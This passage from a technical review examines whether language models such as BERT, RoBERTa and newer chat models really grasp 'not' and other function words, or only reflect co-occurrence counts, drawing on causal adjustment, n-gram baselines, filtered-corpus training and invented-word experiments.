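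Some of the difference between the columns may come from the choice of prompts. Kletz and colleagues selected the verbs again for each column, and RoBERTa-large repeated them less often when the names differed. Only 4,400 and 5,100 combinations remained in those columns, compared with 60,800 for the same name. The remaining combinations are probably those in which the model was most likely to repeat the verb, which would make every drop smaller. The drop for "very" was a third to a half smaller, but this is a much smaller change than the fall from 64.1 to 1.9.

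The published examples also have "really likes to" instead of "is happy to". "Really" made repetition much more likely in the earlier experiment, so comparing these drops directly with those from the main test would be misleading.

The other models did worse. When the second sentence was negated, BERT-large's drop was 41.1 with the same name and 47.9 and 44.7 with different names, so its response did not depend on whether the sentences were about the same person. When the first sentence was negated, RoBERTa-base's drop was 66.9 with a pronoun but only 12.6 with a repeated name. Kletz and colleagues could not tell whether RoBERTa-base treated the two mentions of the name as different people or failed to use the negation.

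### What a pass shows

RoBERTa-large's results show that a negation can stop it from copying a verb, and that this depends on whom the negation is about. They do not show that it then chooses a sensible verb, because any other prediction counts as a success. Gubelmann and Handschuh left the unmodified XLNet model out of their main results because it often predicted closing brackets and other nonsense, which the test would not have counted as errors.

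It is also unclear how close to 100 the drop should be. Kletz and colleagues treat the repeated verb as impossible, but "happy to" often means "willing to". A nurse who doesn't like to drive may still be happy to drive a patient home, so continuing with "She is happy to drive" is odd without a "but", but not contradictory. They do not report how often people would repeat the verb, so there is no human score to compare the models with.

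The main test has more than 100,000 prompts for each model, but they all follow one pattern, with "doesn't like to" and "isn't happy to" as the only negations. A model could do well on these and still fail on "never" or "without". The test also doesn't cover coordination or quantifiers, although the same approach could work for them. For example, the prompt "Joe is a cook or a sailor. Joe isn't a cook. Joe is a ___" contains both candidates, so a general tendency to copy would not be enough to choose "sailor".

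Comparisons between models need care because each model has its own set of prompts. In step 3, RoBERTa-base repeated the verb in 62% of the combinations, compared with 18% to 22% for the other models. This could mean that it copies more readily, or that it more often predicts a second sentence that elaborates on the first. Either way, its prompts may be harder or easier than those of RoBERTa-large. Comparing a model's drop for negation with its own drop for "very" avoids this problem, because both drops are measured on the same names, professions and verbs.

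### Stating the fact for generative models

Kletz and colleagues designed the test for masked models and think generative models would require "a complete rethinking" of it. A left-to-right model would not see the full stop after the blank, so it could continue "She is happy to" with "be a dancer" or "go out and smoke", and the first word would reveal little. Their later paper, *Polarity inversion operators in PLM* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2025), examines BERT-large's internal representations and returns to negated LAMA, but does not offer a generative version of the test.

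Some experiments with generative models, however, include the relevant fact in the prompt. In 2023, Truong and colleagues put an affirmative sentence before some of their negated prompts, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___." The added sentence contains the answer the model should avoid, but including it sharply increased the GPT-Neo models' errors.

Replacing the subject, here "expectorant", with a mask symbol in both sentences made the errors even more frequent. The model could no longer rely on a stored link between expectorants and medicine, so Truong and colleagues concluded that the errors came mainly from repeating words in the prompt. Stating the fact in the prompt meant these models didn't need stored knowledge, but it also made them more likely to copy.

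The 2026 test by Yoon and colleagues allows a similar comparison for current models. Two of its six sets of questions rely on stored facts, two come with documents about invented people, and two come with pictures. One question about an invented person is "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that each model repeated after the negation.

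| Where the model finds the answer | Question set | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | PopQA | 44.7 | 33.7 |
| Stored facts | RippleEdits | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| Documents | PhantomWiki | 60.9 | 33.0 |
| Documents | SynthWorlds | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| Pictures | GQA | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| Pictures | PTR | 42.9 | 31.4 |

If stored facts were the main obstacle, both models should find negation easier in questions about invented people. GPT-5.6 Luna instead repeated its answers more often in both sets with documents than in either set that relied on stored facts. Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well on PhantomWiki as on PopQA but much worse on SynthWorlds. (SynthWorlds is small, with only about 420 question pairs in the half of the data used for testing.)

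Both models repeated their answers least often when the information was in a picture. This may be because a document contains the answer as a word that the model can copy, while most pictures do not. But the questions differ too. Many picture questions are about colors, and it may be easier to think of another color than of another person in an unfamiliar family.

Yoon and colleagues' test has no equivalent of the "very" control, so the effect of negation may be smaller than the reported figures. A question such as "Who is really the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" could serve as that control. The test also always puts the negation in the question. In practice, a model will often get a plain question about a document that contains a negation, which is closer to the prompts about Jessica.

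## Estimating the effect of training-data counts on predictions

Kalouli and colleagues suspected that BERT wrongly predicted "Texas" after Texan cities because the names often appear together in its training text. Counting how often they do would help test this but would not be conclusive, because names that often appear together usually also refer to related things. "Paris" and "France" appear together in 31,535 sentences in Wikipedia and the book collection that BERT learned from, largely because Paris is in France. A model that had learned this fact would complete "Paris is the capital of ___" with "France", but so would a program that ignored the rest of the sentence and always chose the name that appears most often with "Paris".

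Correlations over many prompts have the same problem. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities from Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters with counts of related phrases in their training text. The rank correlation was strongest for trivia questions and not statistically significant for translation. Models also did better on tasks with more related text, but the paper points out that such text could help a model generalize as well as memorize.

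### Three ways counts could decide an answer

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate cause from correlation without retraining models on altered text. They tested three hypotheses about how a model fills the blank in a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in ___":

- **Exact match:** the training text contains this sentence with an answer, and the model repeats it.
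- **Pattern and object:** the model names the place that most often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- **Subject and object:** the model names the place that most often shares a sentence with "Barack Obama", whatever the prompt asks. In their example, this is Chicago.

The subject-object hypothesis matters most for function words, since a model that ignores the pattern also ignores any "not" in it. To test it, Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 "anti-patterns", whose answers are probably different from the original pattern's but of the same type. Some add a negation, as in "X is not located in Y", and others change the content, as in "X was sold to Y". In one example, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France".

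### The causal graph and the adjustment

They then drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In this graph, facts about the world affect how often two names occur together. Facts, counts and phrasing determine which sentences appear in the training text. The text shapes the model, and the model and the prompt produce the prediction.

The graph shows which variables could create a misleading correlation. For example, a pair of names that occurs often is more likely to include the subject's most frequent companion, and the model is also more likely to have learned about it. To remove this influence, Elazar and colleagues used the backdoor formula:

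P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), where the sum runs over every value z of the variables to adjust for.

Here Y means that the model names a certain object, and X means that this object is the one that occurs most often with the subject. "do(X)" means making X true by intervention instead of selecting cases where it is already true. The formula takes the rate of Y within each group z and averages these rates, weighting each by the group's share of all cases.

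The invented figures below show how this works. The groups are pairs of names that the training text mentions together rarely or often.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Model names the object if it is the top companion | Model names the object if it is not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely mentioned | 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Often mentioned | 0.25 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The adjusted rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35% for top companions and 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 60% = 22.5% for other objects. The estimated effect is therefore 12.5 percentage points.

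Now suppose that the object is the top companion in 20% of the rare pairs and 80% of the frequent ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, the object is the top companion in 350, and the model names the object in 190 of these, or 54%. It names the object in 90 of the other 650, or 14%. The unadjusted gap is about 40 points, more than three times the adjusted effect, because most of the top companions are in frequent pairs, where the model names the object more often whether or not it is the top companion.

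The variables to adjust for depend on the hypothesis. For the exact-match hypothesis, they are the phrasing, the fact and how often the subject and object appear in the same sentence. For the pattern-object hypothesis, the only variable is whether the completed sentence appears in the training text. For the subject-object hypothesis, it is the number of sentences containing both the subject and object, grouped into five bands from "0 or 1" to "more than 1,000".

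For each subject and pattern, Elazar and colleagues also paired the word that appears most often with the subject with the word that appears second most often. For instance, the browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google".

### Estimates for 32 models

The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. An effect of 18.5 for subject and object means that the model is 18.5 points more likely to predict an object because that object occurs most often with the subject in the training data.

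| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 further BERT-base models (average) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.4 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| ALBERT-large | 6.3 | 8.2 | 14.0 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 4.2 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

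One control, a program that always gave the true answer, had effects of 1.62, 0 and 0.23, so knowing the facts does not by itself produce a large estimate. The other control, untrained versions of the models with random parameters, had effects close to zero for exact matches and for subjects and objects. But for patterns and objects, the untrained models' effects ranged from −3.5 to 3.6, so ALBERT-base's 3.1 may be noise.

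The averages hide large differences between types of fact. In the 25 further BERT models, the effect of the subject's top companion was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers but 2 for birthplaces. The hypothesis therefore had little support for birthplaces, even though the example used to illustrate it was Obama's birthplace.

RoBERTa's results differ from the others, with a strong effect for patterns and a weak one for subjects. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this may be because RoBERTa, unlike BERT and ALBERT, has no second training task on the relation between sentences. They had only one RoBERTa model, which they trained on BERT's data because RoBERTa's original training text is not public. The 25 BERT models varied little, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the second task.

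They also measured the effects at 84 points in RoBERTa's training, from random parameters to the end of the 83rd pass through the text. The two co-occurrence effects leveled off after about 20 passes. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.4, while accuracy on the facts mostly stayed around 22%. In the late passes, the model therefore seems to have learned to repeat particular sentences without learning more facts.

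Counts can also matter much more early in training than later. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how OLMo-2, a family of models with public training text, answers questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" At the first available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, how often each name appeared in the training text best predicted the model's choice in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

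On the question about countries' areas, the models then tended to choose by position in the prompt. Only the two largest models, with 13 and 32 billion parameters, went on to choose by the true areas. Chan and colleagues note they cannot show that the counts caused the choices in models of this size.

### What the estimates leave open

The backdoor formula gives a causal effect only if the graph is right and includes every common cause. Elazar and colleagues drew the graph from their own understanding of the process. They describe the assumption that nothing is missing as strong and untestable, and they did not estimate how much a missing variable could change the results.

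The count bands are also coarse. "Paris" appears with "France" in ten times as many sentences as with "Germany", but both pairs fall in the band above 1,000, so the adjustment treats them as equally frequent. Some of the estimated effect of being the top companion may therefore come from differences in frequency that the bands don't remove.

The counts include only names that share a sentence, so they miss Obama and Honolulu when one sentence introduces Obama and the next begins "He was born in Honolulu". Retraining on altered text gives more direct evidence. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) replaced documents that contained both names in a recent part of the training text, then retrained OLMo 2. The model learned fewer of the facts but still did 31 to 67 points better than always choosing the most common answer.

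Most importantly for function words, the study tests facts and doesn't isolate the effect of words like "not". A large subject-object effect suggests that a model often neglects the pattern, but the pattern could be "was sold to" or "is not located in", and the published estimates combine these cases. Separate estimates for the negated anti-patterns would show how strongly a model favors an object that often occurs with the subject, even when the pattern contains "not".

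### A baseline made of counts

A simpler check is to give the same test to a program that only counts words. If the program does as well as the language model, the result isn't evidence that the language model has learned more than counts. One such program, an n-gram model, predicts each word from the few words before it. A 5-gram model looks up the last four words in its training text and counts what came next. If that sequence never occurs there, it tries the last three words, and so on.

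In the six-sentence training text from the robin example, a 5-gram model finds "robin is not a" once, in "A robin is not a bird of prey". After "A robin is not a", it therefore gives "bird" a probability of 1. After "A penguin is not a", it has to fall back on "is not a", which occurs twice, and gives "bird" and "shrub" a probability of 1/2 each. The word "not" affects its predictions only as part of a string that occurs in the training text. A language model that makes "bird" less likely in both sentences has learned something that the 5-gram model has not.

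Training-data counts explain much of what real models predict. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used three measures to predict the probability each model gave a word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, the measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. Later in training, they still explained at least half, even in the largest models.

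The test sentences were ordinary text, in which few words depend on a negation, so how well a model handles negation has little effect on the total. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's grasp of "not" comes from counts. A baseline for function words needs test sentences in which the correct prediction depends on the function word.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests models on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation or something similar. A model passes an item if it gives "She does not drink milk anymore" a higher probability than "She drinks milk anymore". Guessing would score 50%. The table compares the average score of 12 multilingual models with that of a 5-gram model in four of the test's 33 languages.

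| Language | Pairs | Multilingual models | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 98.5% | 62.3% |
| Czech | 1,213 | 90.3% | 52.8% |
| Dutch | 1,771 | 88.8% | 60.2% |
| Finnish | 400 | 90.9% | 89.5% |

The average scores for English and Finnish are both above 90%, but only the English average is far above the baseline. In Finnish, four of the 12 models did worse than the 5-gram model. Güven and colleagues also found that models did worst on pairs that n-gram models could not solve.

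The English result is good evidence that models learn more about "not" than the short strings of words it appears in. It is weaker evidence that they learn what "not" means, because a model could learn that "anymore" needs a "not" without learning that "not" makes a true statement false.

A 5-gram model also misses pairs of words that are too far apart to fit in five words, so a second baseline should count pairs at any distance, as Wang and colleagues do within documents. The fairest way to test "not" is to compare how much adding the word changes the model's prediction with how much it changes each baseline's.

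### Searching the training text

Such counts used to take a lot of work for each corpus, but new search tools make them much easier. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public index of 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, a well-known training collection, and web pages from early 2025. Counting a short string in it takes less than half a second. Someone could use it to check whether people often write that quitting smoking isn't easy, which might explain BERT's success on Ettinger's sentences about smokers. But the search finds only exact strings, so each wording needs its own query.

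The index can also show whether a test itself is in the training text. Xu and colleagues found substantial overlap for up to 40% of the sampled items in SQuAD, a widely used reading test. A model trained on that text could do well on those items by recalling them.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead. It finds the longest strings in the answer that also appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, which takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. To keep the display short, it shows only the strings with the rarest combinations of words. This is sensible for tracing a quotation but unhelpful for studying function words, because a string such as "is not a" consists entirely of common words and would rarely be shown.

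The tool also merges overlapping strings, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged string may not occur anywhere in the training text. For example, "a robin is not" and "is not a fish" could merge into "a robin is not a fish", so a new negated sentence would look copied. Even a genuine match doesn't show where an answer came from, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents they retrieve as causes of the answer.

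Researchers can't search the training data of many current models. For example, the makers of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested on negated questions, have not published their training data. Counts from public text can only approximate the counts in that data.

### Hiding one context word at a time

A model's own predictions can show which words it relies on, even if the training text is unavailable. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, mask a word in a sentence and record RoBERTa's probabilities for the blank. They then mask a second word as well and measure how much the probabilities change. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after masking the second word, and M is their average, the change is

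JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the vocabulary. This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the second word makes no difference and 1 if P and Q have no words in common.

Rozner and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentences such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". The first "that" introduces the reason for the excitement and the second introduces its result. Only the result needs "so", since "I was very excited that I saw you" is also fine. A program that relied on nearby words would link "so" to the first "that". In all 31 sentences of this kind, RoBERTa's prediction of "so" depended most on the "that" before the result.

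They also searched the Pile and found about 100 nouns that never appear there in phrases like "day after day". RoBERTa still often predicted that the noun would repeat, though less confidently than for other nouns. This suggests it has learned a general pattern. The evidence would be stronger if they had searched RoBERTa's own training text, which is not the Pile.

These experiments did not measure the influence of "not", "or" or "all". To do so, researchers would also have to check that the word shifts the probabilities in the right direction, because the divergence measures only how much they shift. Suppose "bird" and "fish" are the only possible words for a blank, and "bird" has a probability of 0.8 with "not" masked and 0.3 with "not" visible. The divergence is about 0.19, and it would be the same if "not" raised the probability of "bird" from 0.3 to 0.8.

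A high value can also come from a shared topic. In a sentence about buying a hammer at a hardware store, "hardware" and "hammer" affect each other's predictions. A low value can also be misleading, because masking one clue may have little effect when another clue gives the same information. In "I saw my favorite band, Green Day, in concert", masking "band" hardly changes the prediction of "Green Day", since "concert" is enough to suggest it. Similarly, masking "not" in "She does not drink ___ anymore" might change little, because "anymore" still signals a negation.

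## Controlling what the model has seen in training

Elazar and colleagues mostly estimated the effects of co-occurrence without retraining models on different text, so their results depend on a causal graph that may be incomplete. Researchers who control the training text need fewer assumptions. If the text never says that a robin is not a fish, a model that completes "A robin is not a ___" with "fish" can't have copied that combination of words.

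Similar sentences, such as "A sparrow is not a fish", could still have helped the model. Leaving a combination of words out of the training text rules out copying, but how strongly a correct answer then supports the conclusion that the model has learned the meaning depends on what text remains. Researchers have tried writing all of the training text, choosing or deleting parts of it, and adding words that no text contains.

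### A text with as many negations as affirmations

Kassner and Schütze trained BERT's base version from scratch on artificial sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", where x stands for one of 200 subjects. The 20 adjectives formed ten pairs of opposites. The subjects belonged to ten groups of 20, and the same ten adjectives were true of every subject in a group. Each subject therefore had ten true affirmative sentences and ten true negated ones, which makes 4,000 sentences in all.

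For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained all 20 sentences. For the other 30%, it contained only the affirmative or only the negated ones, and the test asked for the missing kind. For example, BERT might see "x is good" but no negated sentence about x, and then have to complete "x is not ___". It could learn from other subjects in the group, for which it had seen both kinds of sentence, that "bad" fits there and "good" doesn't.

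BERT's accuracy was 0.9 on sentences it had seen and 0.2 on new ones, whether affirmative or negated. The training text contained as many negated sentences as affirmative ones, so this failure can't be explained by negation being rare.

However, the figure of 0.2 is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives the test accuracy as around 0.5, which it describes as no better than guessing. Half of the adjectives are right for any blank, so random guesses would score 0.5. A program that ignored "not" and repeated the adjectives it had seen with x would score zero, because an adjective that is true of x is always wrong after "x is not". A score of 0.2 would therefore suggest that BERT mostly ignored "not", while 0.5 would suggest that it was guessing.

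The artificial text also made memorizing unusually easy. BERT's base version, which has about 110 million parameters, went through roughly 3,400 training sentences 2,000 times. Ordinary text is far too large and varied to memorize in full, so a model gains more from learning general rules. The experiment is good evidence that learning to fill blanks doesn't guarantee a general grasp of "not", but weak evidence about what BERT learns from ordinary English.

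Kassner and Schütze then trained the model to classify sentences as true or false. They made the false sentences by adding "not" to true ones or removing it. The model classified every new sentence correctly, so a network with BERT's architecture can learn how "not" affects truth in this restricted setting.

But the labels gave the model information that the original text lacked, because ordinary text usually omits false sentences rather than marking them as false. Classifying a finished sentence is also a different task from choosing a word for a blank, and InstructGPT's results showed that a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Kassner and Schütze do not report whether the model filled blanks better afterwards, or whether a classifier without the earlier training would have done as well.

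### Facts that the text states and facts it only implies

A model that has learned "not" may still fail to apply it to a particular fact because of how it learned that fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) provide evidence of this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They taught Llama 3 and Gemma models 20 pairs of invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion.

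One version of the training text stated each fact in ten different wordings, and the other only implied it. With real names, a passage from the second version would say that London is colored in red, Paris in green and Rome in blue, and then that the capital city of France is colored in green. "France" appears equally often with all three cities, so counting how often words occur together doesn't reveal which city is the capital.

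Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of "not" with a ratio of two probabilities:

negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

If "not" makes no difference, the ratio is 1. It was close to 1 after training on stated facts, even though the models strongly preferred the right city to other cities, and higher after training on implied facts. Both groups of models started from the same earlier training, and the example passages contain no negation, so the difference probably doesn't come from better knowledge of "not". So a wrong answer to "The capital city of Andoria is not ___" doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned "not".

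The models also answered questions about the facts. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Question | Llama 3 8B: stated | Llama 3 8B: implied | Gemma 7B: stated | Gemma 7B: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
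| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

With only the direct question, both kinds of text would have seemed to work equally well. A larger model didn't solve the problem. On the last question, which combines two facts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 35.0% after training on stated facts and 91.2% after training on implied ones.

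Part of the gain on that question may come from practice, because to predict "green" after "The capital city of France is colored in", a model already has to go from France to Paris and from Paris to green. Such practice less easily explains the gain on the reversed question. The advantage of training on implied facts was smaller with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. The 8-billion-parameter model then answered 74.6% of questions that combined several facts, compared with 61.3% after training on stated facts.

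Zhang and colleagues also undid the training on stated facts in one group of layers at a time. Answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. They therefore trained Llama 3 8B on stated facts, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their values before that training, and trained it again. They intended the reset to remove the co-occurrence statistics and leave room for the model to learn the facts themselves.

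With the reset, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on questions that combine two facts. Training only the lowest third of the layers from the start did not produce a similar improvement. The reset closed about a quarter of the gap between stated and implied facts on the two-fact questions, so the choice of text mattered much more. These questions contain no negation, so the results don't show whether a reset also makes a model respond better to "not".

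### Deleting a construction from real text

Researchers can delete every sentence that contains a certain construction from existing text, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full text. *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) named this method "filtered corpus training". In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), researchers deleted every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word such as "herself". This removed only 0.067% of the sentences, and the researchers checked a random sample of the remaining text by hand.

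Models often learn the grammar of a pattern they have not seen. In "a beautiful five days", for example, "a" comes before a plural noun, which English normally forbids. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found that models could learn this pattern from text with no real examples of it, helped by related constructions. The models must have generalized, but they could have done so without learning what the phrase means.

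*Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested the grammar and meaning of "let alone" separately. "Let alone" joins two phrases much as "and" does, but it normally requires a negation, as in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid". It also conveys that the second item is further along some scale. The training text of 100 million words contained it fewer than 300 times. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25%.

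| Training text | "Let alone" needs a negation | It can't join full clauses | Its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 98.6 | 88.1 | 4.9 |
| Without "let alone" and three similar phrases | 91.9 | 97.6 | 9.3 |
| Without the word "let" | 71.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Without the word "alone" | 85.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Without either word | 62.9 | 0.0 | 6.4 |

A model passed the first test if removing "not" lowered its score for a sentence more with "let alone" than with "and". The second row shows that models can pass without examples to copy. But models that had never seen "let" or "alone" still passed 62.9% of the time, so some of the success does not come from having learned "let alone". Scivetti and colleagues suggest that "and" may be slightly unlikely in negated sentences, where people often use "or".

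The meaning test started with a sentence such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses". The model had to favor "The black sunglasses are more expensive than the red sunglasses" over the reverse. It passed an item only if it favored the correct sentence with the colors in both orders. A model that always favored the same color would get one order right and the other wrong, and so fail almost every item. A score below 25% therefore probably doesn't mean that the models had the meaning backwards.

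GPT-4.1 scored 94% on a multiple-choice version of the meaning test, so larger models can solve it. But nobody removed "let alone" from GPT-4.1's training text, so its score doesn't show whether a model can learn the meaning from indirect evidence.

### Filters for "anymore", "few" and "all"

Few of these studies deal with function words. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and two of their tests come close to doing so. One used pairs of sentences from *BLiMPPI*, the test of words such as "anymore". When the researchers deleted sentences that used these words correctly from the training data, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. The test had only 100 pairs, so 54% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

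The models apparently learned that "anymore" needs a "not" from sentences that contained both words. This isn't evidence against their understanding of "not", because the training text may give them no other way to learn what "anymore" requires.

The other test compared sentences like "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". With 68 million tokens of training text, deleting the relevant examples lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 68.5%. With billions of tokens, the deletion had little effect. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples, and a larger text would leave more of these for the model to learn from. The test measures knowledge of grammar rather than meaning, because "There are all cars" is ungrammatical, not false.

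An older experiment, reported in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021), is more concerned with meaning. It tested whether models group contexts by whether a general word can be replaced with a more specific one without making a true sentence false. "No" allows this replacement but "some" does not. If no birds sing, then no robins sing, but if some birds sing, it doesn't follow that some robins do. Words like "ever" mostly appear in contexts that allow the replacement, as in "No birds ever sing".

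The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models still encoded the distinction after training on text without words like "ever". This suggests that they learned a category related to what a sentence entails, although other words shared by the contexts where "ever" can appear could also have helped.

Grammar tests can't replace such experiments. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) reduced the function words in Wikipedia text to five, one for each grammatical class. "And" and "or" became the same word, so a model trained on this text couldn't learn to distinguish them. Its score on a grammar test was still not significantly lower than that of a model trained on normal English. The test left out items that depended on the choice of function word, but the result shows how well a model can do on grammar without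 learning how "and" differs from "or".

### What filtering leaves behind

Deleting a construction from the training text leaves other sentences that could help a model learn it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues searched for these sentences using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a prediction. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they took the 60,000 most influential sentences that a filter for the pattern would have kept, about 2.5% of the text, and trained new models without them.

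Accuracy fell more than it did for models trained without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. One pattern involved "only", which allows words like "ever", as in "Only Bill would ever complain". The models scored 82% on this pattern, but the extra drop was 42 points, so this seemingly solid result depended on a small part of the training text.

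Some of the evidence left after filtering is barely indirect. For the rule that "this" goes with "sketch" and "these" with "sketches", one influential sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." The filter kept it because it removed the pattern only with nouns used in the test, and "products" was not one of them. The training data therefore still contained the pattern with many other nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check how many direct examples their other filters missed.

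Models don't always use indirect evidence. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), researchers added invented words to the training text. As Sindlinger and colleagues describe the results, models learned how to use a word like "wug" from sentences such as "wug loves herself", but not from less direct ones such as "wug helping the child loves herself".

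Cost limits the scale of all these experiments. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their method, each with only 67 million parameters. Even the 5.6 billion tokens that Sindlinger and colleagues used are about a thousandth of the text that OLMoTrace searches. Larger models may generalize better from the evidence that remains in their training text, and larger training texts contain more of that evidence.

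A more direct test of "not" would remove from the training data every sentence that combines it with the name of an animal, but keep sentences like "A hammer is not a plant". If the model has learned a general meaning for "not", the word should still make "bird" less likely in "A robin is not a ___". None of the filtered-corpus experiments described here included this test.

### Invented words

An invented word does not appear in the training text, so a model cannot use co-occurrence counts to link it to an answer. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, used such words to separate knowing a word's usual contexts from knowing how contexts are related. For example, English speakers know that "ball" is likely after "The kid hit the". They also know that whatever can follow "hit" in that sentence can come before "was hit by the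 kid", and that the same rule applies to a verb they have just learned.

Wilson and colleagues first added two nouns to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. "Thax" named something that was sprayed or loaded, and "gorx" named the place where it went. Each model learned the nouns from 12 sentences, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". This training changed only the new words' vectors. The model then had to choose between the two nouns in sentences with other structures and verbs, such as "The gorx was sprayed with the thax". The models chose correctly 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The vector for "thax" had become similar to those of nouns for substances, so the models may have succeeded by treating it like a familiar word.

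An invented verb was much harder for the models. Wilson and colleagues trained them on active sentences in which some nouns were always the subject of "blorked" and others were always its object. They chose nouns with no clear bias toward either role, so that the models couldn't treat "blorked" like a verb they had already learned. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model favored the correct position for a noun.

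| Model | Active sentences in the usual order | Passive sentences in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.5 | 55.7 |
| RoBERTa | 66.7 | 39.5 |
| DistilBERT | 74.8 | 39.9 |

Scores below 50% mean that the models tended to reverse the roles, as if the noun before the verb always did the blorking. In a passive sentence, "was" and "by" signal that the roles are the other way around. The models used such signals with "sprayed" but mostly failed to apply them to a new verb. This suggests that they had learned what these function words do with particular verbs or kinds of verb, rather than a rule for all verbs. However, the test measures whether the models can tell who does what to whom, and it doesn't isolate the effect of any one function word. Wilson and colleagues also knew of no experiment that explicitly shows people making this generalization, although they think people clearly would.

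Larger models may have a similar limitation. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that these models succeeded with an invented verb only when they could give it a meaning like that of an existing verb.

In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and six other models. One test used a story whose first four sentences established that a "glempkit" was a container by having Jim rinse and cork it. The story ended with "Then he sipped the glempkit", which makes sense only if the word now stands for the contents. In the alternative story, Jim "chipped" an invented substance as if it were a container. GPT-5.4 preferred the first kind of story 75% of the time and Qwen3-32B 85%, compared with 94% for two human annotators. This test does involve meaning, because a model has to work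 out from the context what kind of thing a glempkit is.

Another test was purely grammatical. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although its meaning is clear. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the adjective came before the noun.

| Adjectives | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, like "asleep" | 20 | 22.5 |
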